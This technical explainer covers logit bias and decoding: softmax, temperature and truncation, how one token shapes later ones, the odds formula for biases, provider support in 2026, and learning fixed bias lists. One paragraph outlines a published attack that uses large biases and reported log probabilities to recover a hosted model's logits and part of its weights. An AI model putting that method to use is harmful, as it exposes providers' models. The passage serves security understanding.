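# Logit bias and token-level intervention during text generation: how it works, how it damages text, and what it costs

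## How does a language model choose its next token?

Logit bias is a method for steering the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without retraining it. A language model writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. A logit bias is a number that the user adds to one or more of those scores before the model chooses. A positive number makes a token more likely, and a sufficiently negative one prevents the model from choosing it. More elaborate methods intervene at the same point, and some use a second model to compute new numbers at every step. All of these methods use the same few lines of arithmetic, and much of the damage they do to text arises because each choice affects the ones that follow.

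### Tokens and tokenizers

A language model generates text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a symbol, and it often includes the space before it. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model receives it. Most current tokenizers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters or bytes, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

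Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), which also gives a rule of thumb of 1.25 tokens per English word. A 400-word page is therefore about 500 tokens, each chosen separately. Token boundaries have little to do with spelling. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that language models until recently could not count the letter r in "strawberry" because they received chunks of the word rather than its letters. Since a token can be only part of a word, biasing a token is not quite the same as biasing a word.

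### One step with a vocabulary of four

The prompt plus everything generated so far is the prefix. At each step a neural network reads the prefix and condenses it into one list of numbers, typically a thousand to ten thousand of them. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains, the convenience of logits is that they can be any numbers at all, whereas probabilities must be positive and sum to one. A function called softmax converts the first into the second:

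P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example prefix "So long and thanks for", with "all", "the", "your" and "that" as possible next tokens. Suppose these four are the entire vocabulary and their logits are 2.2, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.5. The exponentials are about 9.03, 6.69, 3.00 and 1.65, which sum to roughly 20.4. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the textbook's probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

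The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities would not change.

### From probabilities to a token

The network outputs this list of probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token from it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". It gives the same result for the same list, but it can miss a more probable sequence because it considers only the next token. Suppose the best token after "all" has probability 0.3, while the best token after "the" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the pair starting with "all", which has probability 0.44 × 0.3 = 0.13, although the pair starting with "the" has probability 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.30. Greedy decoding also tends to produce loops, because a phrase is more likely to appear again when it has just appeared.

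Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into segments whose lengths equal those probabilities. "All" has the longest segment, but the dart still lands elsewhere 56% of the time.

The software usually makes two adjustments before it draws a token. The first is temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that the usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

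The second adjustment is truncation, which discards the least probable tokens and rescales the rest to sum to one. The survivors form a candidate set. The common rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p sets a cut-off at some fraction of the top token's probability and drops whatever falls below it.

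| Token | Logit | Unaltered | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p 0.9, or min-p 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

With min-p at 0.2, the cut-off is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088, just above the probability of "that". A threshold tied to the top token's probability is a plausibility constraint. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, argues for it because the threshold is strict when the top token is highly probable and lenient when many continuations are reasonable. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that a fixed k, which cannot adapt in this way, discards usable tokens when probability is widely spread and can let in poor ones when it is concentrated. The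 order of the steps also affects which tokens remain. If the software applies temperature 2 first, "that" rises to 0.15, and both top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.2 keep all four tokens.

Truncation matters more with a real vocabulary than with four sensible tokens, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Each has a tiny probability, but Aboulalaâ takes 3% as a typical total for the tail. At that rate, the chance of sampling 500 tokens without truncation and never drawing from the tail is 0.97 to the power 500, about one in four million.

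La Rosa tested the effect of a heavier tail on thirteen open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of up to 12 billion parameters. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because more of their replies ran to the length limit or ended without stating an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. La Rosa ran four of these six with truncation at temperature 1.3, and on each the best rule brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. So most of the loss came from tokens in the tail, and a positive bias can make such tokens likely. On the models that kept their accuracy, truncation brought no gain at 0.7 or 1.0.

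### How one token affects the rest

In autoregressive generation, the model adds each chosen token to the prefix and uses the longer text to choose the next one. Nothing in the prefix marks a token as a poor choice made by chance, so the network processes it like any other. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) calls the process irrevocable because the model cannot change an earlier token, though it can write a correction later in the text.

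*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is adding up a shopping bill. The model has just worked out, correctly, that two-thirds of 30 is 20. It continues "So the cleats cost", and the next token is 20 with probability 0.68 or 30 with probability 0.32. After 20, it reaches the right total, 115. After 30, it writes "30 - 20 = 10", carries the 10 through the rest of the sum and reaches the wrong total, 105. Each later step fits the text before it, which makes the wrong token look sensible.

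In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such points systematically in the older model GPT-3.5. At each token of an answer, they swapped in each plausible alternative and let the model finish the text many times. In one question about an actor, the correct name stayed the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which the outcomes shifted sharply to a wrong name. Some forks fell on content words, as expected, but others fell on punctuation marks and spaces.

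Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. The timing of an error also seems to matter. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that runs recovered less often from computing faults injected early in generation than from those injected late. This evidence is only suggestive here, because a hardware fault is a cruder disturbance than an odd token.

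An implausible token does not always derail the text after it, though Aboulalaâ writes that it does. A well-known argument goes further and concludes that models cannot write long texts reliably, because with a 1% chance of error per token, only 37% of 100-token texts (0.99 to the power 100) would be free of error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replies that tokens are not equally important. It gathers evidence that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argues that most errors elsewhere, such as a substituted synonym, change nothing downstream. Its account combines other people's measurements, and nobody has yet measured the error rates together on one benchmark. Still, it fits the shopping bill, where almost any word except the price could have varied harmlessly. In practice, the two kinds of token are hard to tell apart. Troshin and colleagues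 note that two strong candidates may mean that both are fine, or may reflect uncertainty about which is right, and the probabilities alone do not settle it.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives each token in turn. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options each time. If the third token has probability 0.001 instead, perplexity rises to 20. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with a calculation and explains that per-token scores are not comparable between models with different tokenizers because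 the same text yields different numbers of tokens.

One model can measure the perplexity of text that another model wrote. Troshin and colleagues used an older Llama 2 model to score text from a Llama 3.1 model, and treated high perplexity as a sign of incoherence. Low perplexity is a weaker sign of quality, because text that repeats endlessly also has low perplexity.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an altered distribution P and the original Q, it is

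D(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the top-k column in the table, the sum is 0.57 × ln(0.57/0.44) + 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.33), or about 0.26. Temperature 0.5 changes the distribution less, with a divergence of about 0.08. The result depends on the order of the two distributions. From the original to the top-k version, the divergence is infinite, because "your" has a probability of 0.15 in the original and zero in the top-k version.

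### Where one can intervene

There are five ways to change a model's output: reword the prompt, retrain the weights (the numbers set by training), shift the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to the logits), change the logits themselves, or wait for finished text and then rewrite it or choose between versions. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues for changing the logits, though it is promoting its own method of that kind. It objects that prompts act only indirectly, that training requires data and ties the result to one model, and that changing activations can harm fluency. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing a prompt requires only the input box, while changing activations requires access to the model's internals.

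Logit bias acts at the fourth place, after the network computes its scores and before softmax turns them into probabilities. It does not change the prompt, the weights or the activations. In its simplest form, it is a fixed list of tokens, each with a number to add to its score.

An intervention on a model's token scores can be dense or sparse. A dense intervention changes the scores at every generation step, while a sparse one changes them only at selected steps. A fixed list of biased tokens that applies throughout a reply is dense, even if it contains only one token.

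Interventions also differ in whether they judge single tokens or whole texts. Dense and sparse interventions both commit to one token at a time, while whole-output methods judge, reweight or select complete texts. Best-of-N, for instance, generates N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Low temperature favours likely tokens at each step. A similar method can be defined to favour likely whole texts, but *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) shows that in general no single temperature applied token by token reproduces it. The greedy example above shows why, because "all" is the more likely first token but the more likely two-token text begins with "the".

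## What does adding a number to a token's score do?

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e^b, where e is about 2.718. A token's odds are the probability that it is chosen divided by the probability that it is not, so a token with probability 0.2 has odds of 0.25. A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, a bias of 5 multiplies them by about 148, and a bias of −5 divides them by about 148.

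### The odds formula

The rule follows from softmax. Let z be the token's logit, and let R be the sum of exp(logit) over all the other tokens. Before the bias, the token's probability is

p = e^z / (e^z + R)

The bias changes z to z + b, which multiplies e^z by e^b and leaves R alone:

new p = e^b × e^z / (e^b × e^z + R)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^z + R turns e^z into p and R into 1 − p:

new p = e^b × p / (1 − p + e^b × p)

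Adding a bias to one token's score changes that token's probability but keeps the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportions to one another. In the four-token vocabulary for "So long and thanks for", a bias of 1 on "your" raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.32. The probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.35 and that of "the" from 0.33 to 0.26, but "all" is still 1.35 times as likely as "the".

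Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* gives figures from a real model that can be checked against the formula. Latitude makes the text game AI Dungeon, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time. When its developers asked GPT-3 for the capital of France, the token " Paris" (with its leading space) had a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered it to 20%, and the formula gives 21%. The unbiased token " France" rose from 1.9% to 2.6%, matching the formula.

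Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a bias works only relative to the other tokens. Adding 5 to one token has the same effect as subtracting 5 from all the others. If a user added 100 to both "your" and "that" in the four-token vocabulary, the model would choose between those two in their original ratio.

The table applies the formula to four starting probabilities.

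| Starting probability | Bias −100 | Bias −5 | Bias 1 | Bias 5 | Bias 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.007 | 0.73 | 0.993 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00007 | 0.027 | 0.60 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.000007 | 0.0027 | 0.13 | almost exactly 1 |
| One in a billion | 4 × 10⁻⁵³ | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | almost exactly 1 |

A bias of 100 makes even a one-in-a-billion token practically certain, whether or not the token makes sense there. Most of the range from −100 to 100 is redundant, although it looks like a percentage scale. Raising a token's probability to one half takes a bias of 4.6 if it starts at 0.01, 6.9 if it starts at 0.001 and 20.7 if it starts at one in a billion.

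These figures come from running the formula backwards. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CreditDecoding*, do the same for diffusion language models, which fill in many blanks at once instead of writing left to right. Such a model typically commits to a token once its probability passes a threshold, and they calculate the smallest boost needed to pass it. That boost depends heavily on the token's current probability, which is unreliable early on. They warn that adding the calculated amount directly can amplify noise and lock in errors. A fixed bias on an ordinary model has a related problem, because a number that suits a token at one step may be far too large or too small at the next.

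### Certain and uncertain steps

Adding a small bias b to a token's score changes its probability p by about b × p × (1 − p). For a given b, the change is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

In the shopping bill that Troshin and colleagues used, the right token, "20", had a probability of 0.68 and the wrong one, "30", had 0.32. A bias of 1 on "30" would raise its probability to 0.56, making the wrong total more likely than the right one. If the model had instead given "20" a probability of 0.999, the same bias on another token at 0.001 would raise that token only to 0.0027, and even a bias of −5 on "20" would leave it at 0.87.

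A mild bias therefore tends to leave spellings, set phrases and well-known facts unchanged, and mostly affects choices between tokens with similar scores. This is usually what the user wants, but changing such a choice can still do harm, as in the shopping bill example.

Under greedy decoding, a bias changes the output only if it changes which token scores highest. In Latitude's test, which used greedy decoding, GPT-3 still answered " Paris" with a bias of −1, because that token's probability, 20%, was still slightly higher than the 18% for " par". With a bias of −10, the answer changed to lower-case " paris", which is two tokens in GPT-3, " par" and "is".

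### A bias that applies at every token

A bias on a fixed list of tokens applies at every step, so small changes in probability add up over a reply. A token with probability 0.001 at each step appears on average 0.1 times in 100 tokens, or about once in ten replies of that length. A bias of 5 raises its probability to about 0.13 per step. If nothing else changes, the token then appears about 13 times in 100 tokens.

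In its help article on logit bias, OpenAI uses a bias of 5 to encourage the word "microwave" after the prompt "To reheat the soup, use a", and recommends a smaller value if the word comes up too often. In an earlier version of the article, which used the example of a site offering microwave recipes, OpenAI reported that a bias of 1 often failed to produce the word, while 10 produced it too often.

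For example, suppose a 100-token recipe has one natural place for " microwave", where the token's probability is 0.2, and everywhere else its probability is one in a million. These numbers are made up but realistic.

| Bias | Probability at the natural place | Expected appearances elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 2.1 |

A bias of 5 nearly guarantees the word "microwave" where it fits and almost never inserts it elsewhere. A bias of 10 barely raises its probability where it fits any further, and inserts it twice in the recipe where it does not belong. The safe range depends on how improbable the token is where it does not belong. If that probability is one in a million, a bias of 5 is harmless, but if it is 0.001, the same bias produces the 13 appearances calculated above.

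In practice, each appearance of the token becomes part of the prefix and affects later predictions. A model may be less likely to write the same word twice in a row, but repeated phrases tend to lead to more repetition, so the count can be higher or lower than the estimate. A frequency penalty, another common setting, counters runaway repetition by lowering a token's logit each time the token appears. With a penalty of 1 per appearance, five appearances would cancel a bias of 5.

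Accumulation also affects the length of a reply, because the model stops by generating a special end-of-text token. If that token has probability 0.001 at each step, a reply runs to about 1,000 tokens on average. A bias of 5 on the token reduces the average to about eight. Microsoft's documentation uses a bias of −100 on the end-of-text token as its example, which makes the model keep writing until it reaches a length limit or some other stopping rule. A bias of 100 on an ordinary token has much the same effect, since the model writes that token at every step and never generates the end-of-text token.

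### Temperature

If the software adds the bias b before it divides by the temperature T, it divides the bias too, which multiplies the token's odds by e^(b/T) instead of e^b. A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by 148 at temperature 1, by about 22,000 at temperature 0.5 and by 12 at temperature 2. According to its documentation, vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models on servers, uses this order. It adds the biases, applies repetition penalties, divides by the temperature, applies min-p and finally applies top-k and top-p.

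A lower temperature does not always help the biased token, however, because it also widens the gap that the bias has to close. A token with probability 0.001 and a single rival at 0.999 is 6.9 behind in logits. A bias of 5 leaves it 1.9 behind, and a bias of 10 puts it 3.1 ahead.

| Temperature | Probability with bias 5 | Probability with bias 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
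| 2 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

At low temperature, a bias well below 6.9 has almost no effect, and one well above it makes the token almost certain to be chosen. A high temperature makes this change more gradual, so a bias tuned at one temperature needs checking at another.

At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, meaning the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so a bias changes the choice only when it changes which token scores highest. vLLM's *Logits Processors* explains that the engine must still apply biases in this case because they can change the top token. The engine skips min-p when every request it is handling is greedy, since min-p never changes the top token.

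### Truncation

A bias can keep a token that truncation would otherwise remove, but only if the software applies the bias before truncating. In the four-token example, min-p at 0.2 discards "that", whose probability of 0.08 is just under the cut-off of 0.088. If the software first adds a bias of 1 to "that", its probability rises to 0.19, the cut-off falls to 0.078 and the token stays. If the software truncates first, no finite bias can restore the token.

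A large bias applied before truncation can also remove every other token. A bias of 5 on "that" raises its probability to 0.93 and the cut-off to 0.19. The other three tokens fall below the cut-off, so "that" appears every time instead of 93% of the time.

Two widely used open engines, vLLM and llama.cpp (a program for running models on one's own computer), add the bias first. Debian's copy of the source file *sampling.cpp* shows that llama.cpp applies logit bias before the adjustable steps. In either engine, a strong enough bias can therefore promote any token in the vocabulary, including tokens the unaltered model would not have kept as candidates.

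After adding the bias, llama.cpp's server by default truncates first and applies the temperature last, according to its Debian manual page, *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*. vLLM uses the reverse order. So a token faces the cut-off with its full bias b in llama.cpp, but with b/T in vLLM, where the temperature has already divided both the bias and the gap by T.

Suppose the top token has probability 0.5, the biased token has 0.001, and min-p is 0.05, llama.cpp's default. A bias of 3 raises the biased token to only 4% of the top token's probability, so llama.cpp drops it at any temperature. With the same bias and min-p at temperature 1.5, vLLM keeps the token because it compares the two probabilities after temperature has flattened the distribution, when the ratio is 12%.

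Truncation also means that someone who raises a bias in small steps may see no change for a while and then a sudden one. With these numbers and temperature 1, any bias below 3.2 leaves the token's probability at zero, and a bias of 3.2 raises it to about 2%.

Checking a bias by reading the reported probabilities can also mislead. GPT-3's reported probabilities included the bias, so Latitude could see the probability of " Paris" fall. By default, vLLM reports the probabilities from before the bias is applied, so they look the same whether or not the bias is working.

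### The parameter, and why tokens are not words

OpenAI calls the parameter logit_bias. It takes a list of token IDs, which are the tokens' numbers in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and a bias for each. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's chat interface, gives a range of −100 to 100 and says that −100 should ban a token and 100 should make the model select only that token. It lists the biases as whole numbers, so the smallest nonzero bias multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.7. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) puts OpenAI's limit for the list at 300 tokens, out of vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands.

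The IDs refer to tokens, but most users think in words. OpenAI's first example is the prompt "Once upon a", which nearly always leads to "time". Preventing that word requires banning two tokens, "time" and " time" with a leading space. In the earlier version of the article, a bias of −100 on both made the model continue with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Poe's *The Raven*. In the second example, a recipe writer has no pot and bans "pot", but the model may write "saucepan" instead.

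Capital letters create further variants. A player of AI Dungeon asked not to see the word "suddenly", which the game associated with sudden death. Latitude found three tokens for it in GPT-3's vocabulary: " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". The fourth form, lower case without a space, was not a single token, so GPT-3 could still produce it from several tokens. The current OpenAI article also warns that a banned word can return with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens. Punctuation is just as hard to ban, because a quotation mark can be a token by itself or part of a token with the letter that follows it.

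Words that the tokenizer splits are the hardest to block. To stop " paris" in lower case, a user has to penalise " par" or "is", which are also words themselves or parts of other words. Latitude penalised the first piece and accepted that this would also block some rare but acceptable words. After it banned both " par" and " Paris", GPT-3 answered the question about the capital with "France is a country".

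Encouraging a split word is even harder because a fixed bias ignores the prefix. A bonus on "is" applies at every step, not only after " par". This would probably produce many stray occurrences of "is" and few extra mentions of Paris. To treat a sequence as a unit, the software needs a rule that looks at the preceding tokens. vLLM does this for bans with a separate filter that checks what the model has already written.

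Token IDs also differ between tokenizers. In the OpenAI user forum thread *`logit_bias` not working as it did before*, one user reported that biases that worked with gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4 and gpt-4-turbo did not work with gpt-4o. Another pointed out that gpt-4o uses a different tokenizer, so the old IDs could now refer to unrelated tokens.

In a second thread, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, an English summary says that a customer prefers "an онлайн chat", using the Russian word for "online". An outdated token ID or a bias against the English word could have caused this. OpenAI's older article printed the IDs for its examples. The current one looks them up with the model's own tokenizer and says that an error at that step means the word is not a single token.

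### Who offers it in late 2026

OpenAI still documents logit_bias, but its help article limits it to "supported Chat Completions models". Chat Completions is the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces, and the company recommends the newer one, Responses, for new projects. The parameter's reference page also warns that support varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

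Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, was more definite. In mid-2025 it listed logit_bias as unsupported with reasoning models, along with temperature, top-p and reported log probabilities. Users who compiled a table of the GPT-5 series in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* reached much the same conclusion. They noted that gpt-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is off, but did not mention logit_bias in that exception.

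A user in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, tried the parameters one by one on gpt-5-chat-latest, which answers without reasoning first, and found that it accepted logit_bias. OpenAI's list of models also still includes gpt-4o and gpt-4.1, which predate the GPT-5 series and don't reason first either. So logit_bias is most dependable on OpenAI's service with models that are no longer the company's strongest.

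Google's Gemini interface appears never to have had an equivalent. A developer asked for one in the forum thread *We need a logit_bias parameter*, and someone replied that they would pass it on as a feature request.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can avoid these restrictions, because vLLM and llama.cpp both offer logit bias and have direct access to the logits. llama.cpp also accepts a bias of minus infinity, which makes a token's probability exactly zero. Its option to ignore the end-of-text token works this way. With a reasoning model, a fixed bias applies to the reasoning as well as the answer, so banning a word to tidy up the answer also prevents the model from using it while reasoning.

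Logit bias can create a security risk for hosted services. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack that combines it with reported log probabilities. A service normally reports log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but an attacker can add a large bias to any token to push it into that group, then read its log probability and subtract the bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers the full list of logits for a prompt, and enough of these lists reveal part of the model's weights. The attack needs both features, and in the user's test gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit_bias but rejected requests for log probabilities.

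## What can one fixed list of biases achieve?

A user who writes a bias list by hand has to guess which tokens to bias and by how much. A program can instead learn a bias for every token in the vocabulary from examples of good and bad output. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned such lists for three open-weight models and added the same biases at every step of every reply. The lists raised one model's score on competition mathematics by about three percentage points and shortened two models' answers by 5 to 8%. A fixed list is so limited because, as their theory explains, the best bias for a token depends on the text before it.

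### Why the best bias depends on the prefix

Learning requires a reward, a number that measures how good a finished text is. For a mathematics question, the reward might be 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that pursued reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so Cohen and colleagues start from a standard compromise, the KL-regularized objective. It looks for the distribution q over whole texts that maximises

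average reward under q − τ × D(q‖p₀)

Here p₀ is the unaltered model's distribution over texts, D is the KL divergence, and τ sets the price of moving away from p₀. The solution is

p*(text) = p₀(text) × e^(reward/τ) / C

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute p* into the objective, which then rearranges into τ × ln C − τ × D(q‖p*). Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p*. With τ at 1, a text with reward 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to a text with reward 0. With τ at 0.2, it becomes 148 times as likely.

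To write one token at a time, the model needs the next token's probability under p*. That probability comes from adding up all the texts that begin with the prefix and the token, which gives

p*(token | prefix) is proportional to p₀(token | prefix) × soft value

A token's soft value is the average of e^(reward/τ) over the texts the unaltered model would write if it chose that token next. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e^b, so the ideal bias for each token is the logarithm of its soft value.

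In the shopping bill, the right price, "20", had a probability of 0.68, against 0.32 for "30". Suppose 95% of the texts that continue from "20" reach the right total, against 5% of those that continue from "30". With τ at 1, the soft values are 0.95 × e + 0.05 = 2.63 and 0.05 × e + 0.95 = 1.09. Their logarithms are 0.97 and 0.08, so the ideal correction favours "20" by 0.89 and raises its probability to 0.84. In another bill, where the right price is 30, the same calculation would favour "30" by as much, so no single list of biases can make both corrections.

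### When a fixed list is exact

A fixed list reproduces the ideal correction exactly if the logarithm of the soft value splits into a part that depends only on the token and a part that depends only on the prefix:

ln(soft value) = δ(token) + c(prefix)

The prefix part is the same for every token at a given step, so it cancels in the softmax, and the fixed list δ supplies the part that depends on the token. Some prefixes can be far more promising than others under this condition, but the gap between any two tokens must be the same everywhere. If ending the reply is better than writing "Furthermore" by 0.5 at one point, it must be better by 0.5 at every point.

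Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a very small example in which the condition fails. Two tokens, A and B, compete at each of two steps, and the right answer is AB. The model prefers A at the first step and B at the second, by 0.4 in logits each time. A fixed bias of more than 0.4 towards A produces AA, and one towards B produces BB. They calculated that random biases redrawn at each step give AB 36% of the time, but random biases kept fixed for both steps give it only 20% of the time. Keeping them fixed would have helped if the right answer had been AA and the model had preferred A both times.

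Mathematical content contains many choices like AB. Layout, tone and the decision to stop are closer to AA, because the same preference tends to hold throughout a reply. Other methods use a trained value model to estimate the soft value at each prefix, which removes the restriction to one fixed list but requires a second model.

### What the mismatch can cost

In practice the split is only approximate. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower limit on what a fixed list gains over the unaltered model:

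gain in average reward ≥ (V/R) × (1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8)

The rewards lie between 0 and R, and T is the length of the text in tokens. V is the variance of the reward across texts that the model writes for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The mismatch ε is the largest distance, at any prefix, between the ideal correction and the fixed list. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all tokens, after accounting for any amount added equally to every token's logit at that prefix, which softmax ignores.

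The term with V is the minimum gain from the ideal correction. It depends on variance because reweighting can only favour good texts that the model already writes some of the time. If a model that scores 30% on a test gets the same 30% of questions right every time, V is zero and so is the minimum gain. If it has a 30% chance on every question, V is 0.21.

The term with ε is the most reward that can be lost to the mismatch. At each step, a mismatch of ε produces a KL divergence of at most ε²/4 between the fixed-list model and the ideal one, so over T steps the total divergence is at most Tε²/4. By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any outcome differ by at most the square root of half this total, which is ε√(T/8). Multiplying by R converts this into a limit on the lost reward, which doubles when the text is four times as long.

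With realistic numbers the guarantee is very weak. For a right-or-wrong reward, V cannot exceed 0.25, and for a reply of 1,024 tokens √(T/8) is 11.3, so the formula guarantees a gain only if ε is below about 0.022. In the example of the two bills, the best compromise leaves "20" and "30" equally likely, and the mismatch on those two tokens alone is 0.63. The bound then allows a loss of about 7, although accuracy can't fall by more than 1. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter, but it can't predict how well a given list will do.

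The experiments also depart from the theory's assumptions. They use greedy decoding instead of sampling. For the accuracy experiments, Cohen and colleagues set the reward to 0 for a right answer and minus infinity for a wrong one, which is outside the range the bound allows. This choice simplifies the method, because the exponentiated reward becomes 1 or 0 whatever the value of τ, and the soft value of a token becomes the chance of a right answer if the model chooses that token now.

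### Learning the list from sampled texts

The list should reflect each token's average soft value over many prompts and positions. The direct way to measure this would be to insert each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary at many points and let the model finish the text every time. Cohen and colleagues avoid that expense by reusing texts the model writes anyway:

1. The unaltered model writes a number of texts for each training question, and a program scores every finished text.
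2. The program picks random positions in each text and looks up the probability the model gave to the token it wrote there.
3. It credits that token with e^(reward/τ) divided by that probability.
4. It adds up each token's credits and divides by the total number of positions.

Dividing by a token's probability corrects for how often it appears. A token with probability 0.01 appears a hundredth as often as one with probability 1, so each appearance counts a hundred times as much. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring, and the estimate is right on average.

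For rare tokens, however, an estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million everywhere and the program examines 100,000 positions. About nine times out of ten, the token never appears and its estimate is zero. If it appears once, in a text with a correct answer, its estimate is 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10, although the quantity being estimated is a probability and cannot exceed 1. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Cohen and colleagues collected 64 texts per problem and examined 128 positions in each. Positions in the same text share one reward, so they carry less information than 128 independent observations. In the accuracy experiment, only 28.5% of the vocabulary appeared at least once in the examined positions.

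To limit the damage, they add a small constant α to every estimate before taking the logarithm, then shift the whole list so that its average is zero. With α at 0.05, estimates of 0.001 and 0.002 receive biases 0.02 apart instead of 0.69. A token that no sampled position contained gets a finite bias instead of minus infinity. The constant does much less to correct a single estimate that is far too high, and some of those estimates remain in the finished lists.

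This procedure doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it does need the probability of each token the model writes. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* that commercial services hold back useful adaptation methods by withholding logits. The finished list must also be applied to the logits during generation. Cohen and colleagues did this through vLLM, which lets users run their own code on the logits. OpenAI's interface, which accepts at most 300 tokens and only whole-number biases, could apply only a shortened, rounded version of the list.

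### Accuracy on mathematics and science questions

Cohen and colleagues tested the accuracy lists on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta. Besides MATH, they used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The figures after ± are 95% intervals, which they computed by repeatedly resampling the test questions.

| Test | Questions | Unaltered (%) | With learned list (%) | Extra right answers |
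|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 30.30 ± 1.26 | 33.14 ± 1.30 | 142 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 33.89 ± 2.50 | 34.80 ± 2.50 | 12 |
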